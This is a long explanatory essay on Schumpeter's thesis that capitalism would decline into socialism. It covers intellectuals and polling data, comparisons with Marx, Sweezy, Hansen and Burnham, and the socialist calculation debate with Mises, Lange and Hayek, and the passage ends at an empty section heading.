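Managers' pay has also changed since Schumpeter wrote that executives could gain nothing beyond salary and bonus except by illegal or semi-illegal practices. During the 1990s, share options and share awards became the largest part of pay for the heads of big American companies, so a manager who raises the share price can now legally make the kind of fortune an owner could.

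Americans distinguish between small owners and giant firms, as Schumpeter did. Gallup's August 2025 survey, *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.*, found that 95 per cent viewed small business positively, but only 37 per cent viewed big business positively, down from 58 per cent in 2012. Schumpeter expected distrust of large corporations to spread to private enterprise as a whole. So far it has not, since 81 per cent viewed free enterprise positively.

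### Critical reasoning and the intellectuals

Schumpeter traced critical reasoning to everyday economic life, where mistakes show quickly. If a man's stick breaks and he recites a spell over the pieces, he soon learns that the spell does not work, whereas a spell for luck in love or battle is harder to disprove. Capitalism strengthened this habit of reasoning by adding numbers, above all through double-entry bookkeeping, which lets a merchant work out his profit or loss. People carried the habit into science and medicine, then began to ask why there should be kings, popes or tithes, and Schumpeter argued that they would eventually ask the same about property.

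Schumpeter thought defenders of property could not save themselves by pointing to the enormous rise in living standards. The benefits of capitalism show only over the long run, and an unemployed worker would have to forget his own situation to appreciate them. People take rising incomes for granted but resent insecurity. They also blame the social order for everyday disappointments unless they feel some loyalty to it, and calculation does not create loyalty. Critics would replace each refuted accusation with another, because capitalism's judges already had "the sentence of death in their pockets".

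Resentment has little political effect until somebody organises it. Schumpeter expected intellectuals to do this, by whom he meant people who influence others through speech and writing but have no direct responsibility for practical affairs. A doctor is an intellectual in this sense when she writes about foreign policy, but not when she treats patients. In the Middle Ages most intellectuals were monks, and the church controlled them. Printing, cheap newspapers and a paying public made their successors independent. Business owners may dislike what these people write, but they cannot suppress it without damaging the legal freedoms they need themselves.

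As universities expand, they produce more graduates than there are suitable jobs. Some find no work, some earn less than well-paid manual workers, and some will not do manual work but lack the ability for a profession. Schumpeter expected such people to drift into occupations with vague standards and to take their resentment with them. Since a richer society pays for more education, hostility would grow with every economic success. The intellectuals would give the labour movement its theories and slogans, write speeches for politicians, and win over civil servants with a similar education, though they would not create popular discontent themselves.

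In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), the economist Friedrich Hayek called Schumpeter's chapter on intellectuals "illuminating" and agreed that they had great long-term influence. He described them as "secondhand dealers in ideas" and thought that once they had turned to socialism, politics would eventually follow. But he explained their views differently from Schumpeter. He believed most intellectuals were honest and judged each issue by whether it fitted their general picture of the world. Engineers had achieved so much by planning that a planned society looked like the next step. In his view, an able person who accepted the existing order also had many routes to success, while an equally able person who wanted to change it would find an intellectual career the most promising.

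If disappointment makes intellectuals hostile to capitalism, as Schumpeter thought, the successful ones should be friendlier to it. Hayek had the impression that the most brilliant and successful university teachers were the most likely to be socialists, though he gave no figures. He also thought the trend could change if defenders of a free society offered a programme bold enough to excite people who care about ideas. On Schumpeter's account, such a programme would do little good because arguments would not remove intellectuals' grievances.

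### How graduates vote

Gethin and colleagues assembled surveys from more than 300 elections between 1948 and 2020. In the 12 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, the most educated tenth of voters were at first 15 percentage points less likely than everyone else to vote for the left, which here includes the American Democrats, socialists and greens. The gap had closed by the 1990s, and by 2016–2020 the most educated were 10 points more likely to vote for the left. The researchers controlled for income, age, religion and many other differences between voters.

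Schumpeter was right that educated people would move to the left, although more educated voters were still more likely to vote conservative three decades after his death. Disappointment over jobs does not look like the main reason for the shift, because highly educated voters earn more than average and the shift appears with or without adjusting for income.

Private property does not seem to be the main issue either. In the 1960s a party's position on social and cultural questions, such as immigration and the environment, had no correlation with its appeal to educated voters. By the 2010s the correlation was nearly 0.5, while pro-market parties attracted high earners much as they had 60 years before. Gethin and colleagues warn that party manifestos cannot establish what caused the shift, and Schacht-Picozzi argues in *The Decline of Social Democratic Parties* that economic policy matters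 too. He finds that parties do better among less-educated voters when they promise to change what the market pays people, as a minimum wage does, rather than to redistribute income through taxes and benefits. If so, the voters who most want to change how the market sets pay are those without degrees, which fits poorly with a theory that graduates lead the attack on capitalism.

American evidence supports Schumpeter somewhat better. Zingher (2026), in *Educational Polarization in American Politics*, finds that people with more education are more liberal on economic issues as well as on social and cultural ones. On many measures, the gap between Americans with postgraduate degrees and those with bachelor's degrees is as large as the gap between those with bachelor's degrees and people who finished only high school. Postgraduates are also the fastest-growing group, up from 9 per cent of the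 population in 2000 to 14.5 per cent. However, an opinion article summarised in Briefly's *Real "Diploma Divide" Is in Identity, Not Beliefs* describes graduates as more conservative than other Americans on economic matters.

Universities seem to move few students to the left. Dolan (2026), in *The diploma divide is real*, reports a psychological study in which students moved left during their education, but by much less than is commonly believed. This fits Hayek's idea that people who already differ politically choose different careers. It is less of a problem for Schumpeter than it looks, because the graduates he describes turn against capitalism after they leave university, when they cannot find the work they expected.

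### What people mean by socialism

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 54 per cent of Americans viewed capitalism positively, down from 60 per cent in 2021 and the lowest figure since Gallup first asked the question in 2010. Views of socialism had changed little over the years, with 39 per cent positive and 57 per cent negative. But among Democrats, 66 per cent viewed socialism positively, compared with 42 per cent for capitalism.

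The following year Gallup asked people to say in their own words what was good and bad about each system. *How Americans View Capitalism, Socialism and Free Enterprise* reports that the most common answer to what is good about socialism was "nothing", given by 30 per cent. A safety net or access to services such as health care, education and housing was mentioned by 26 per cent, and equality by 23 per cent. Few praised government control. Among those aged 18 to 34, 13 per cent saw nothing good in socialism, compared with 42 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

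Schumpeter defined socialism as central control of production, which most of these people were not praising. A country can pay for everyone's health care while private owners still decide which factories to build. People were asked what they liked, which is not quite the same as what they think the word means, and the 19 per cent who complained of government overreach may have had something closer to his definition in mind. Still, the polls support his claim that capitalism would lose affection more than they support his claim that people would want its opposite. When Gallup asked what was wrong with capitalism, 23 per cent named inequality or unfair benefits for the rich, and governments can reduce both without owning industry.

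### Smaller families and shorter horizons

Schumpeter considered the weakening of the family even more important than the weakening of property. He thought it made sense for a business owner to work and save all his life, far beyond what he could spend, only if he had a family to provide for, though economists had called this behavior self-interest. Once couples weigh the money, comfort and freedom they give up to have children, many have fewer or none, and contraception makes the choice easier. Flats, hotels and restaurants replace the large house that a wealthy family used to need. A businessman without heirs has less reason to build a fortune, and he plans only for his own lifetime.

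This could happen even if innovation remained as difficult and personal as ever. Entrepreneurs would still have plenty to do, but fewer people would think it worth doing.

Schumpeter suggested counting marriages with one child or none as a rough measure of the change. American birth rates rose sharply soon after he wrote, but the baby boom ended in the 1960s, and in almost every rich country women now have fewer than two children on average. The effect on saving is less clear. Michael Hurd's *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests* (1987) followed retired Americans through the 1970s and found that those with children ran down their wealth at least as fast as those without. If people saved mainly for their children, the parents should have kept more. But Hurd studied ordinary households, and Schumpeter was writing about business owners, who may behave differently.

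Being able to sell a business also gives an owner reason to plan beyond his own lifetime. Suppose that a factory costs 1 million and will earn 80,000 a year for 30 years, or 2.4 million in total. An owner who expects to live for another 15 years would collect 1.2 million himself, and if he has children, he may also count the 1.2 million that they would receive. An owner without children can still gain from the later years by selling the factory after 15 years to someone who wants the remaining earnings. Somebody must have the savings to buy it, and pension funds and companies now do much of the saving that Schumpeter attributed to business families.

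Schumpeter's earlier book *The Theory of Economic Development* suggests another reply. In it he gave entrepreneurs three motives: the dream of founding a "private kingdom" (usually with a dynasty to inherit it), the will to fight and win, and the joy of creating something. Only the dynasty requires children, so founders who have none can still want to beat their rivals or see their product in use.

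Schumpeter thought that business people who had lost their long-term purpose would also lose faith in capitalism and adopt its critics' ideas. There are some signs of this in a PsyPost report on four decades of data, which describes higher-status groups as moving gradually to the left. But high status partly reflects education, and the highest earners have remained less likely than others to vote for the left. In Gethin and colleagues' figures, the gap between the highest-earning tenth of voters and the rest was about 10 points in the 2010s, compared with 15 in the 1960s.

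### Voters against the experts

For socialism to follow, people would also have to accept the officials who replaced the owners, and Schumpeter assumed that they would. He wanted elected politicians to leave many decisions to expert bodies, citing the Bank of England and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. Langlois observed in 2026 that voters are now widely rebelling against such technocrats, officials whose authority rests on their expertise. He notes that populists used to attack aristocrats but now attack the experts whom Schumpeter had treated as a protection against populism. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a related complaint in his 2026 book, which the hosts of the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't* summarised as arguing that a college-educated elite took over liberalism and used it to remake other people's values.

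The critical reasoning that Schumpeter expected to undermine owners can undermine officials too, since anyone who asks why shareholders should control a factory can also ask why a ministry should. Schumpeter noticed that workers distrusted intellectuals and that an "impassable gulf" separated the two groups, but he thought intellectuals could still win workers over with flattery and promises. Gethin and colleagues found instead that as the most educated voters moved to the left, the less educated moved towards conservative and anti-immigration parties, so intellectuals were losing the followers Schumpeter expected them to lead.

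## How does the argument differ from Marx's?

Like the German philosopher and economist Karl Marx (1818–1883), Schumpeter expected capitalism to undermine itself and socialism to follow. He acknowledged the agreement and opened his 1942 book with four chapters on Marx. The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy, a close friend of Schumpeter's, thought he had taken Marx as a model and tried to build a rival system, according to an article in MR Online. James Tobin, a former student, called Schumpeter the economist who turned Marxism upside down, according to New Left Review.

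They disagreed about most of the reasoning that leads to the conclusion:

| Question | Marx | Schumpeter |
|---|---|---|
| What drives change? | Competition forces capitalists to reinvest their profits | Entrepreneurs carry out innovations |
| Where does profit come from? | Unpaid labour | Temporary gains from innovation |
| What happens to wages? | They stagnate or fall | They rise |
| What part do crises play? | They foreshadow the final breakdown | They help the economy adjust to innovations |
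| Who brings capitalism down? | An organised working class | No single group: owners stop defending it and public authorities take over |
| What is socialism? | Rule by the workers, leading to a society without classes | Central control of production, under any kind of government |

### Marx's argument

Marx's theory of profit starts from the idea that goods exchange in proportion to the labour it takes to make them. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he applied this idea to workers. An employer buys a worker's capacity to work, and its price depends on the labour needed to feed, clothe and house the worker. Suppose this takes 5 hours a day, and the worker works for 10. The employer pays for 5 hours of labour and sells the product of 10. The difference is *surplus value*, which Marx considered the source of all profit. Nobody has cheated, since the worker receives the full price of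 what he sells and customers get full value for their money. Exploitation, in Marx's sense, requires only that one class owns the factories and another has nothing but its labour to sell.

Competition forces capitalists to reinvest much of this surplus, a process Marx called *accumulation*. A cotton manufacturer who spends all his profits on himself will soon face a rival with better machines and lower prices. Large firms can usually produce more cheaply than small firms and take customers from them, so fewer and fewer capitalists control industry.

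Accumulation also tends to reduce the *rate of profit*, which is profit as a percentage of the money invested. In Marx's theory only labour creates surplus value, but firms spend a growing share of their money on machines. A firm that spends 50 on wages and 50 on machinery and materials, and makes a surplus of 50, earns 50 per cent. If it later spends 150 on machinery and materials while its wages and surplus stay the same, it earns 50 on an investment of 200, or 25 per cent. Marx knew that employers could delay the fall, for example by getting more work out of each employee.

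In Marx's account, machines put people out of work. The unemployed compete for jobs and keep wages down, so misery grows along with output. Marx noticed that depressions came about every ten years, and he sometimes treated them as previews of a final breakdown. Workers also come together in factories, where they learn discipline. Eventually they revolt and take the means of production from the few remaining owners.

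### What Schumpeter rejected

Schumpeter did not think surplus value could explain profit. A manufacturer builds machines to sell, so their price has to cover their cost. Parents don't raise children for that reason, so wages don't have to match the cost of raising a worker. Also, if every employer gained 5 hours of unpaid work a day from each employee, they would all try to hire more people, and competition for workers would raise wages until the gain disappeared.

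Marx could answer that employers don't have to raise wages while unemployed people are waiting for jobs. Schumpeter replied that Marx had borrowed his theory of unemployment from the English economist David Ricardo, who had used a numerical example to show that machinery might reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo had shown only that this was possible, but Marx's theory depended on it continuing to happen.

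Schumpeter conceded that employers might always have some surplus in a constantly changing economy, because new gains could replace those that competition removed. This makes Marx's surplus look much like entrepreneurial profit. Kurz notes that Schumpeter agreed with his teacher Böhm-Bawerk that profit does not come from exploitation, but considered Böhm-Bawerk's attack on Marx a failure.

The source of profit matters to the prediction because it determines how long profit can last. In Marx's theory, capitalists can earn profits as long as they own the factories and workers do not, whereas in Schumpeter's they earn profits only while somebody innovates. Routine innovation therefore threatens the income of the bourgeoisie only if Schumpeter's theory is right.

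Schumpeter thought the weakest part of Marx's theory was its prediction that workers would become more miserable, since real wages in the industrial countries had risen for decades. Some Marxists defended the prediction by saying that it concerned workers' share of national income, but Schumpeter answered that this share hardly changed over time. Labour's share of corporate income later fell by about five percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012, according to Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). But workers can still buy more with a smaller share of a much larger total, and Marx's argument required them to become desperate enough to revolt.

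Other Marxists argued that colonies and new farmland had only postponed the misery. Schumpeter replied that capitalism deserved credit for the results, because businesses had opened up those lands with railways, ships and farm machinery.

Schumpeter may have read Marx too narrowly. Marx wrote in *Capital* that the worker's lot, "be his payment high or low, must grow worse", which suggests that he was also thinking of insecurity and exhausting, monotonous work. Rising wages do not refute that claim, but they make a revolution less likely because well-paid workers have more to lose.

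Schumpeter also denied that capitalism would break down economically. New products constantly threaten each firm's profits, but the average rate of profit need not fall. He could cite a Marxist, Rudolf Hilferding, against the idea that concentration leads to collapse. Hilferding, whom Schumpeter had known as a student in Vienna, argued in *Finance Capital* (1910) that concentration might make capitalism more stable. Schumpeter thought Hilferding went too far, but agreed that Marx had not proved his case.

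Schumpeter thought that even Marx's own theory did not require violent revolution. Marx expected economic development to prepare the way for socialism, and he thought England might make the change peacefully. Schumpeter agreed that socialism would not arrive by itself and that somebody would have to take deliberate action, but he thought a parliament could do this by passing laws.

### What he kept

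Schumpeter kept Marx's idea that an economic process transforms society from within. Rahim (2006), in *Marx and Schumpeter*, distinguishes two theories in Marx's view of history, that economic forces keep changing society and that every society divides into people who own the means of production and people who live by their labour. Schumpeter called the theory of economic forces one of the greatest achievements of sociology and the theory of classes its "crippled sister". He objected that families constantly rise into the upper class and fall out of it, and he compared defining a capitalist by what he owns to defining a soldier as a man who happens to have a gun.

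In Marx's account, another class defeats the bourgeoisie, but in Schumpeter's, the bourgeoisie declines because it no longer does anything society needs. Foster (1983), in *Theories of Capitalist Transformation*, points out that Marx gave no importance to the loss of economic leadership as a cause of capitalism's downfall.

Schumpeter also admired Marx for predicting the rise of big business when most firms were still small. Both men thought giant firms would make it easier to socialise industry. But Marx stressed that large factories would create a united working class, while Schumpeter stressed that large firms would eliminate small owners and eventually entrepreneurs. He borrowed Marx's language, writing that the giant firm "expropriates the bourgeoisie as a class". In his account, capitalists lose their position to the companies they created, and this does not require any action by workers.

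Marx and Schumpeter both predicted socialism, but they meant largely different things by it. Marx wanted workers to control production and the rest of society. Schumpeter's definition requires only central control, and he said that a socialist society could be aristocratic, warlike or ruled by priests. Foster concludes that we learn relatively little from the shared prediction, and he is right, because an economy planned by a hereditary elite would fulfil Schumpeter's prediction while contradicting what Marx hoped for.

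### Are success and failure so different?

Schumpeter ended his case against capitalism's survival by playing down his disagreement with Marx, writing that there was "not so much difference as one might think" between attributing capitalism's decay to its success and attributing it to its failure. Elliott (1980), in *Marx and Schumpeter on Capitalism's Creative Destruction*, likewise finds "striking and neglected similarities" between them. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Friedrich Engels credited the bourgeoisie with greater wonders than the Egyptian pyramids, and Marx expected capitalism to fall because its productive power would outgrow private ownership. Foster accepts that this similarity is important but thinks Elliott makes too much of it.

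Schumpeter's remark fairly describes what people might see towards the end. If business owners stop caring about the distant future, they save and invest less, and growth slows. Schumpeter thought capitalism's tendency to destroy itself might first appear as slower progress. People would then see an economy in trouble, as Marx expected, even though the trouble had begun with prosperity.

Marx and Schumpeter gave different causes for the end of capitalism. If wages doubled over fifty years and unemployment stayed low, Marx's prediction would be harder to defend, because workers would have less reason to revolt. Schumpeter expected incomes to rise and thought they would pay for more universities and more critics of capitalism. The two diagnoses also call for different remedies. Higher wages and unemployment insurance could relieve the misery that Marx thought would cause a revolution, but they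 would not make shareholders care more about their factories.

Schumpeter's explanation is also harder to test than Marx's. He could treat prosperity as the cause of capitalism's decline and stagnation as its result, so the growth rate alone could not prove him wrong.

### Sweezy's reply

Sweezy, Schumpeter's former teaching assistant, put the strongest Marxist objection to him in person, before a packed auditorium at Harvard in the winter of 1946–47. Nobody knew of a detailed record of what the speakers had planned to say until 2011, when Foster found Sweezy's outline inside his copy of Schumpeter's book. Monthly Review's *Insights from the Sweezy-Schumpeter Debate* prints the outline with Foster's commentary.

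Sweezy accepted that Schumpeter's entrepreneurs existed, but denied that they drove the economy. A capitalist uses money to buy labour and materials, sells the product for more money, and starts again with the larger sum. Anyone who stops loses out to competitors, so capitalists look for innovations that will protect their profits. In Sweezy's view, the entrepreneur merely "falls in with" this process.

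If 100 textile firms are all trying to cut their costs and one of them develops a better loom, the other 99 must copy it or close. Sweezy did not need to assume that an exceptional person ran the successful firm, because with so many firms under pressure, one of them would probably have found a better loom sooner or later.

Schumpeter had already accepted part of this argument. In his chapter on Marx's economics, he wrote that firms must follow an innovator and reinvest their profits to avoid being undersold. This explains why the other 99 firms copy the loom, but it explains less well who introduces it first. Coach operators also competed with one another, yet mostly other people built the railways.

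A Marxist can reply that those people needed huge sums, which came from profits that earlier capitalists had accumulated. Schumpeter thought that banks could create the money for anyone with a promising plan. Foster contrasts this with Marx's view that only capitalists have access to the means of production. In practice, a founder without money usually has to persuade people who have it. Accumulation explains well why capitalism produces so many attempts at innovation and so much money to fund them. Schumpeter's theory better explains why newcomers often make the largest changes while established firms, which are under the same pressure, do not.

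The two theories also start from different models of an economy without growth. As Foster explains, Marx kept the capitalists in his model and assumed that they consumed their whole surplus. Growth begins when they reinvest it, so accumulation appears to be the cause. Schumpeter removed the entrepreneur, and profit with him, so growth begins when the entrepreneur returns. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books compares this capitalism without profit to a monarchy without kings. Neither model proves what causes growth in a real economy, because each economist chose what to leave out.

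If Sweezy is right, routine innovation would not ruin the bourgeoisie. Its members would still receive profits because they owned the firms, competition would still make them invest, and salaried researchers would supply the innovations. Capitalism might still lose its political support for Schumpeter's other reasons, but the decline of the entrepreneur would contribute little to that loss.

Sweezy ended by asking whether Schumpeter still believed his 1928 argument that the economy would become steadier as large firms took over innovation. The Great Depression had begun the year after he made it. Eduard März, an economist in the audience, recalled that Schumpeter ignored the challenge and praised the American economy at length. Schumpeter could have answered from his own book, where he wrote that the slump of 1929–32 did not disprove a tendency towards milder fluctuations. He had also observed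 that a steadier economy is not necessarily better able to withstand political attack.

Paul Samuelson recalled in 1970 that the economist Wassily Leontief, who chaired the debate between Schumpeter and Sweezy, summed it up by comparing capitalism to a patient. Both speakers agreed that the patient was dying, but Sweezy's diagnosis was cancer and Schumpeter's was a neurosis that had taken away the patient's will to live.

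### Hansen and the shortage of investment

Sweezy also argued that capitalists might try to save more than they could profitably invest. Suppose a country produces goods worth 1,000. Workers receive 700 and spend it all. Capitalists receive 300, spend 100 on themselves and save 200. If firms want to buy only 150 worth of new buildings and machines, goods worth 50 remain unsold, so firms cut production and dismiss workers.

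Alvin Hansen, Schumpeter's colleague at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion without relying on Marx. In *Full Recovery or Stagnation?* (1938) and *Fiscal Policy and Business Cycles* (1941), he built on the ideas of the British economist John Maynard Keynes to argue that the shortage of investment could last, because population growth was slowing, settlers had occupied the new lands, and new industries seemed to need less capital than the railways had. He thought government spending would have to fill the gap.

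Schumpeter devoted a chapter to this theory of "vanishing investment opportunity", and Monthly Review identifies Hansen as his main target. He answered its arguments one at a time:

- **Population.** Couples with fewer children can spend the money on other things. Poor countries with growing populations have many needs but do not generate the most demand.
- **New land.** Other opportunities can replace it. Schumpeter suggested that aviation might prove more important than the conquest of India had been.
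- **Technology.** Farmers may cultivate the best land first, but nobody knows which inventions are still to come, so there is no reason to think that the best have already appeared.
- **Cheaper equipment.** Almost every useful new process saves capital as well as labour. Even railways probably needed less capital than it would have taken to carry the same traffic by coach and cart.

Schumpeter claimed only that these causes gave no reason to expect slower growth over the next forty years. American output more than tripled in that time, which supports him. But the period is not a clean test of Hansen's theory, because two of the conditions that worried Hansen had changed: birth rates rose after the war, and government spending stayed far above its 1930s level. The economist Lawrence Summers revived the theory in 2013, after another slow recovery.

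Schumpeter and Hansen also disagreed about what government could do. The New York Review of Books describes a 1939 class in which Hansen's students learned that only deliberate government spending could rescue the economy. Schumpeter visited and told them that a depression was like a good cold shower for capitalism. If Hansen was right, governments could keep capitalism going by spending enough. Schumpeter feared that such policies would weaken private enterprise and help bring about the socialism he predicted.

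### Burnham and the managers

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, published *The Managerial Revolution* in 1941, a year before Schumpeter's book. He argued that modern production was too complicated for owners to run, so control was passing to executives, engineers and government administrators. He expected capitalists to lose the class struggle but thought workers were too weak and disorganised to win it. Managers would instead bring industry under state ownership and become the new ruling class.

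Burnham did not call this socialism, because to him the word meant a classless society. It would be socialist by Schumpeter's definition, so their forecasts are more similar than their terms suggest.

Burnham and Schumpeter differed more about how the change would happen. Burnham believed that every large social group tries to increase its power, and he expected managers to take control from the owners. Schumpeter expected the owners to lose the will to defend their property, so his argument did not require managers to seize control.

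Burnham's argument also concerns a different kind of work. His managers coordinate production, which Schumpeter considered ordinary management rather than innovation, so salaried managers could run every factory without making the entrepreneur obsolete.

Burnham took the mass unemployment of the 1930s as evidence that capitalism was finished, an inference Schumpeter rejected. Burnham also admired the efficiency of Nazi Germany's economy and wrongly expected Germany to win the war, one of several predictions George Orwell criticised in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946). Germany's defeat does not show that managers would fail to gain power elsewhere, but those who do gain it have little reason to abolish private ownership if they can become owners themselves, as many American executives have done.

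## Did Schumpeter think socialism would work?

Schumpeter devoted the third part of his 1942 book to the claim that a public authority could take over industry and make it work. At the start he asked, "Can socialism work?" and replied, "Of course it can." His forecast needs this claim because business owners who have lost the will to defend capitalism might still keep their factories if nobody else could run them.

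Schumpeter thought socialism could work if industry had reached the right stage of development and the country could get through the change of system. He also thought it was risky to compare an economy people had lived in with one that existed only as an idea.

### The blueprint

Schumpeter used a simple model to show that a planned economy could make rational decisions. In the model, a central board controls all land, machinery and materials. Everyone receives a voucher of the same value to spend in state shops before it expires at the end of the period. If coats pile up and shoes run out, the shops lower the price of coats and raise the price of shoes until they have sold everything.

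Shop prices show the board what people want, but not how much of each material to give each industry. Schumpeter therefore set three rules for the managers of every industry. They must produce as cheaply as they can. They must pay the board a stated price for every unit of labour, land or material, out of what they have earned from consumers. They must keep producing until the price of their product equals its *marginal cost*, the cost of making one more unit. The board sets a single price for each input and adjusts it until managers ask for exactly the amount available.

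For example, suppose that the board has 4 tonnes of copper, which can go into cables or saucepans. Consumers would pay the following amounts for the products of each extra tonne, after the factories have covered their other costs:

| Tonne of copper | Value in cables | Value in saucepans |
|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 700 |
| Second | 800 | 500 |
| Third | 600 | 300 |
| Fourth | 400 | 100 |

The board gets the most from its copper by sending 3 tonnes to the cable factory and 1 to the saucepan factory, for a total value of 3,000. It can reach this result without seeing the table by trying different prices. If it charges 450 a tonne, the cable factory asks for 3 tonnes and the saucepan factory for 2, which is more than the board has. If it charges 750, the cable factory asks for 2, the saucepan factory asks for none, and half the copper is left over. If it charges 550, the cable factory asks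 for 3 and the saucepan factory for 1, which uses all the copper.

These prices would be only numbers in the board's accounts. Land would have a price too, so that managers did not waste it, but no landlord would collect rent. Schumpeter denied that socialists who used prices would be borrowing from capitalism, because anyone, even Robinson Crusoe, who has scarce things to divide among several uses has to compare those uses.

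The rules don't settle how much a socialist economy should invest. To build a new railway, people must work longer or consume less during construction. The board could pay them a premium for saving, but Schumpeter thought it more natural for parliament to vote on total investment, as it votes on the army's budget.

### Mises, Barone and Lange

Schumpeter was answering the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who had argued in 1920 that a socialist economy could not calculate rationally. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) explains Mises's reasoning. If nobody owns machines and materials privately, there is no market for them. Without a market, they have no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Without such prices, planners cannot work out which of the things they could make are worth making. Engineers can tell the planners how many cables or saucepans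 their copper would make, but not that a third tonne of copper used for cables is worth 600 while a second tonne used for saucepans is worth only 500.

Schumpeter thought the Italian economist Enrico Barone had settled the question in 1908, twelve years before Mises raised it. Barone wrote equations for the conditions that a ministry of production would have to satisfy, and they were much like those that describe a competitive market. Schumpeter concluded that the equations were enough to determine every price and quantity, so the planners' problem had a definite solution.

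Other opponents of socialism, including Lionel Robbins and Friedrich Hayek, objected that the task would be too complicated for any board in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that the board would not have to solve any equations. It could raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up, as in the copper example. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, recalled a feeling at the time that Lange had "decisively won the argument for socialist planning". Heilbroner decided in 1990 that Mises had been right, but Schumpeter's opinion was respectable in 1942, so no hidden motive is needed to explain why he held it.

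Schumpeter was slightly more cautious than Lange. He thought a board that reacted only to price changes might miss the right answer altogether, so he proposed "informed trial and error". Officials would start with a good idea of the right quantities, especially if they could draw on the experience of the large firms they had taken over.

### Hayek's criticism

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. If a planner had all the relevant figures, he wrote, only a problem of logic would remain, but nobody has them all. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Statistics cannot convey this to a central board, because statisticians must lump together things that differ in location and quality.

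Prices pass on the part of this knowledge that other people need. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise. They do not have to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Near the end of "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek criticised Schumpeter by name. Schumpeter had written that consumers, in evaluating the goods they buy, "ipso facto also evaluate the means of production" used to make them. Hayek replied that they do not. Someone can choose a saucepan without judging the value of copper, which also depends on how much copper there is and what else people can make from it. Only a single mind that knew all of this at once could work out the price of copper from the demand for saucepans and cables. Hayek also blamed Schumpeter for the myth that Barone had solved the problem of socialist calculation. Barone had described what a rational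 allocation would look like, but had not shown how anyone could find it.

Hayek was right about the sentence he quoted, and about Barone, but his criticism is weaker against the rest of the blueprint. The managers in the copper example use their own knowledge to decide how much to order, without having to send that knowledge to the board. Schumpeter wrote that the "men on the spot" could have almost any amount of freedom. Hayek also wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", guided by prices.

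Two difficulties remain. In a market, a trader who hears that a copper mine has flooded can buy copper before anyone else, and his purchase raises the price at once. In the blueprint, the price stays at 550 until the board notices a shortage. The board also has no good way to check that managers produce as cheaply as they can. As Hayek observed, keeping costs down is a constant struggle, and the same equipment can produce at very different costs. In a competitive industry, a careless manager loses customers to a cheaper rival, who may be a newcomer, but Schumpeter's socialist board would prohibit new firms.

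Both difficulties grow with the amount of change. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", and he conceded that planning would be much easier if a board could fix detailed plans for long periods. Schumpeter expected socialism to take over an economy in which this was becoming possible. Hayek denied that modern industry had become so predictable. He pointed out that even a highly mechanised plant depends on outside suppliers for unexpected needs, such as tiles for its roof. So he and Schumpeter disagreed partly about how far economic life can become routine.

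### What planning might save

Schumpeter thought a planned economy might be more efficient than the big-business capitalism it replaced. Capitalist managers spend much of their energy guessing what competitors will do and where the economy is heading. Under socialism, they could find out what other managers planned and agree with them on a common course. They would not need spare factories to fight price wars.

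Planners could also prevent slumps by spreading new ventures evenly over time. In a capitalist economy, a crisis in the cotton industry may stop house-building. Under socialism, the board could respond to such a crisis by moving workers and materials into building more houses. It could also order every plant to adopt a better method, though Schumpeter considered this a minor advantage because capitalism already deals fairly efficiently with firms that fall behind.

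Schumpeter expected socialism to gain little from abolishing the idle rich. Americans with incomes of $50,000 or more received about $13 billion in 1929, out of a national income of about $93 billion. But much of that money went to taxes, savings and gifts for public purposes, and a socialist government would have to pay for such things too. The group's personal consumption came to about 4.6 per cent of national income, and he put the share of those who did no work at 1 or 2 per cent at most.

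Schumpeter was particularly interested in how much effort business and the state spend fighting each other. Many of the best lawyers spend their time defending companies against the government, and tax officials fight companies over how much they owe. A socialist board could set each person's income from the start. Schumpeter thought it would be absurd for the board to "pay out incomes first" and then run after people to recover some of the money.

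Schumpeter called socialism "a stride beyond big business", because a central board would coordinate the whole economy much as a cartel coordinates an industry. Socialism would need a huge bureaucracy, but large companies had already trained many of the people who would staff it. He acknowledged that these savings were theoretical, and an actual bureaucracy might fail to achieve them.

### Where would new products come from?

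The socialist blueprint has no place for entrepreneurs, who carry out innovations in Schumpeter's own theory. They could not found firms to introduce new products or keep the temporary profits from those that succeeded, so a planned economy would need another source of innovation.

When Schumpeter discussed progress under socialism, he asked readers to suppose that somebody had already designed a better machine. Managers must adopt it because they have orders to produce as cheaply as possible. At the old output and price they would make a profit, so they would know to expand production. The example shows how a planned economy could use an improvement, but it leaves out who would design the machine, who would pay for the designs that failed, and who would overrule the officials whose equipment it made obsolete.

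Schumpeter expected routine innovation to replace the work of entrepreneurs under socialism. If trained teams can produce better machines to order, a ministry can employ them as well as a company can, and little is lost when the entrepreneurs go. He therefore described an economy that was ready for socialism as one in which progress had "become mechanized and planned". He thought the United States of 1932 was not ready, because electrification, chemistry and building still offered great opportunities, and a government that took over industry then would have wasted much entrepreneurial energy.

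In a chapter he wrote in 1938, Schumpeter judged British industries in the same way. He thought the government could nationalise banking, insurance, inland transport, coal mining, electricity supply, steel and building without serious loss. Steel had "sown its wild oats", so officials could run it with the help of "a huge research department". But he expected more from private enterprise in electrical engineering, and he doubted that nationalisation would succeed in most of the chemical industry, where private firms had been active.

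Schumpeter's confidence in socialism depends heavily on his belief that innovation can become routine. A society content with its standard of living could do without innovation, and he allowed that an "idyllic" socialism of this kind might succeed. But if people wanted their incomes to keep rising and new products still depended on entrepreneurs, they would have a strong reason, on his own theory, to keep capitalism.

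Even a good research department achieves little if managers ignore its results, and managers who can settle their plans with every other plant no longer face the threat of a rival's new product. Schumpeter also admitted that bureaucracy often has "a depressing influence on the most active minds", because it gives them little scope for initiative and makes it easy for others to smother their efforts. He knew "no simple recipe" for avoiding this.

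### Mature industry, an orderly transition and discipline

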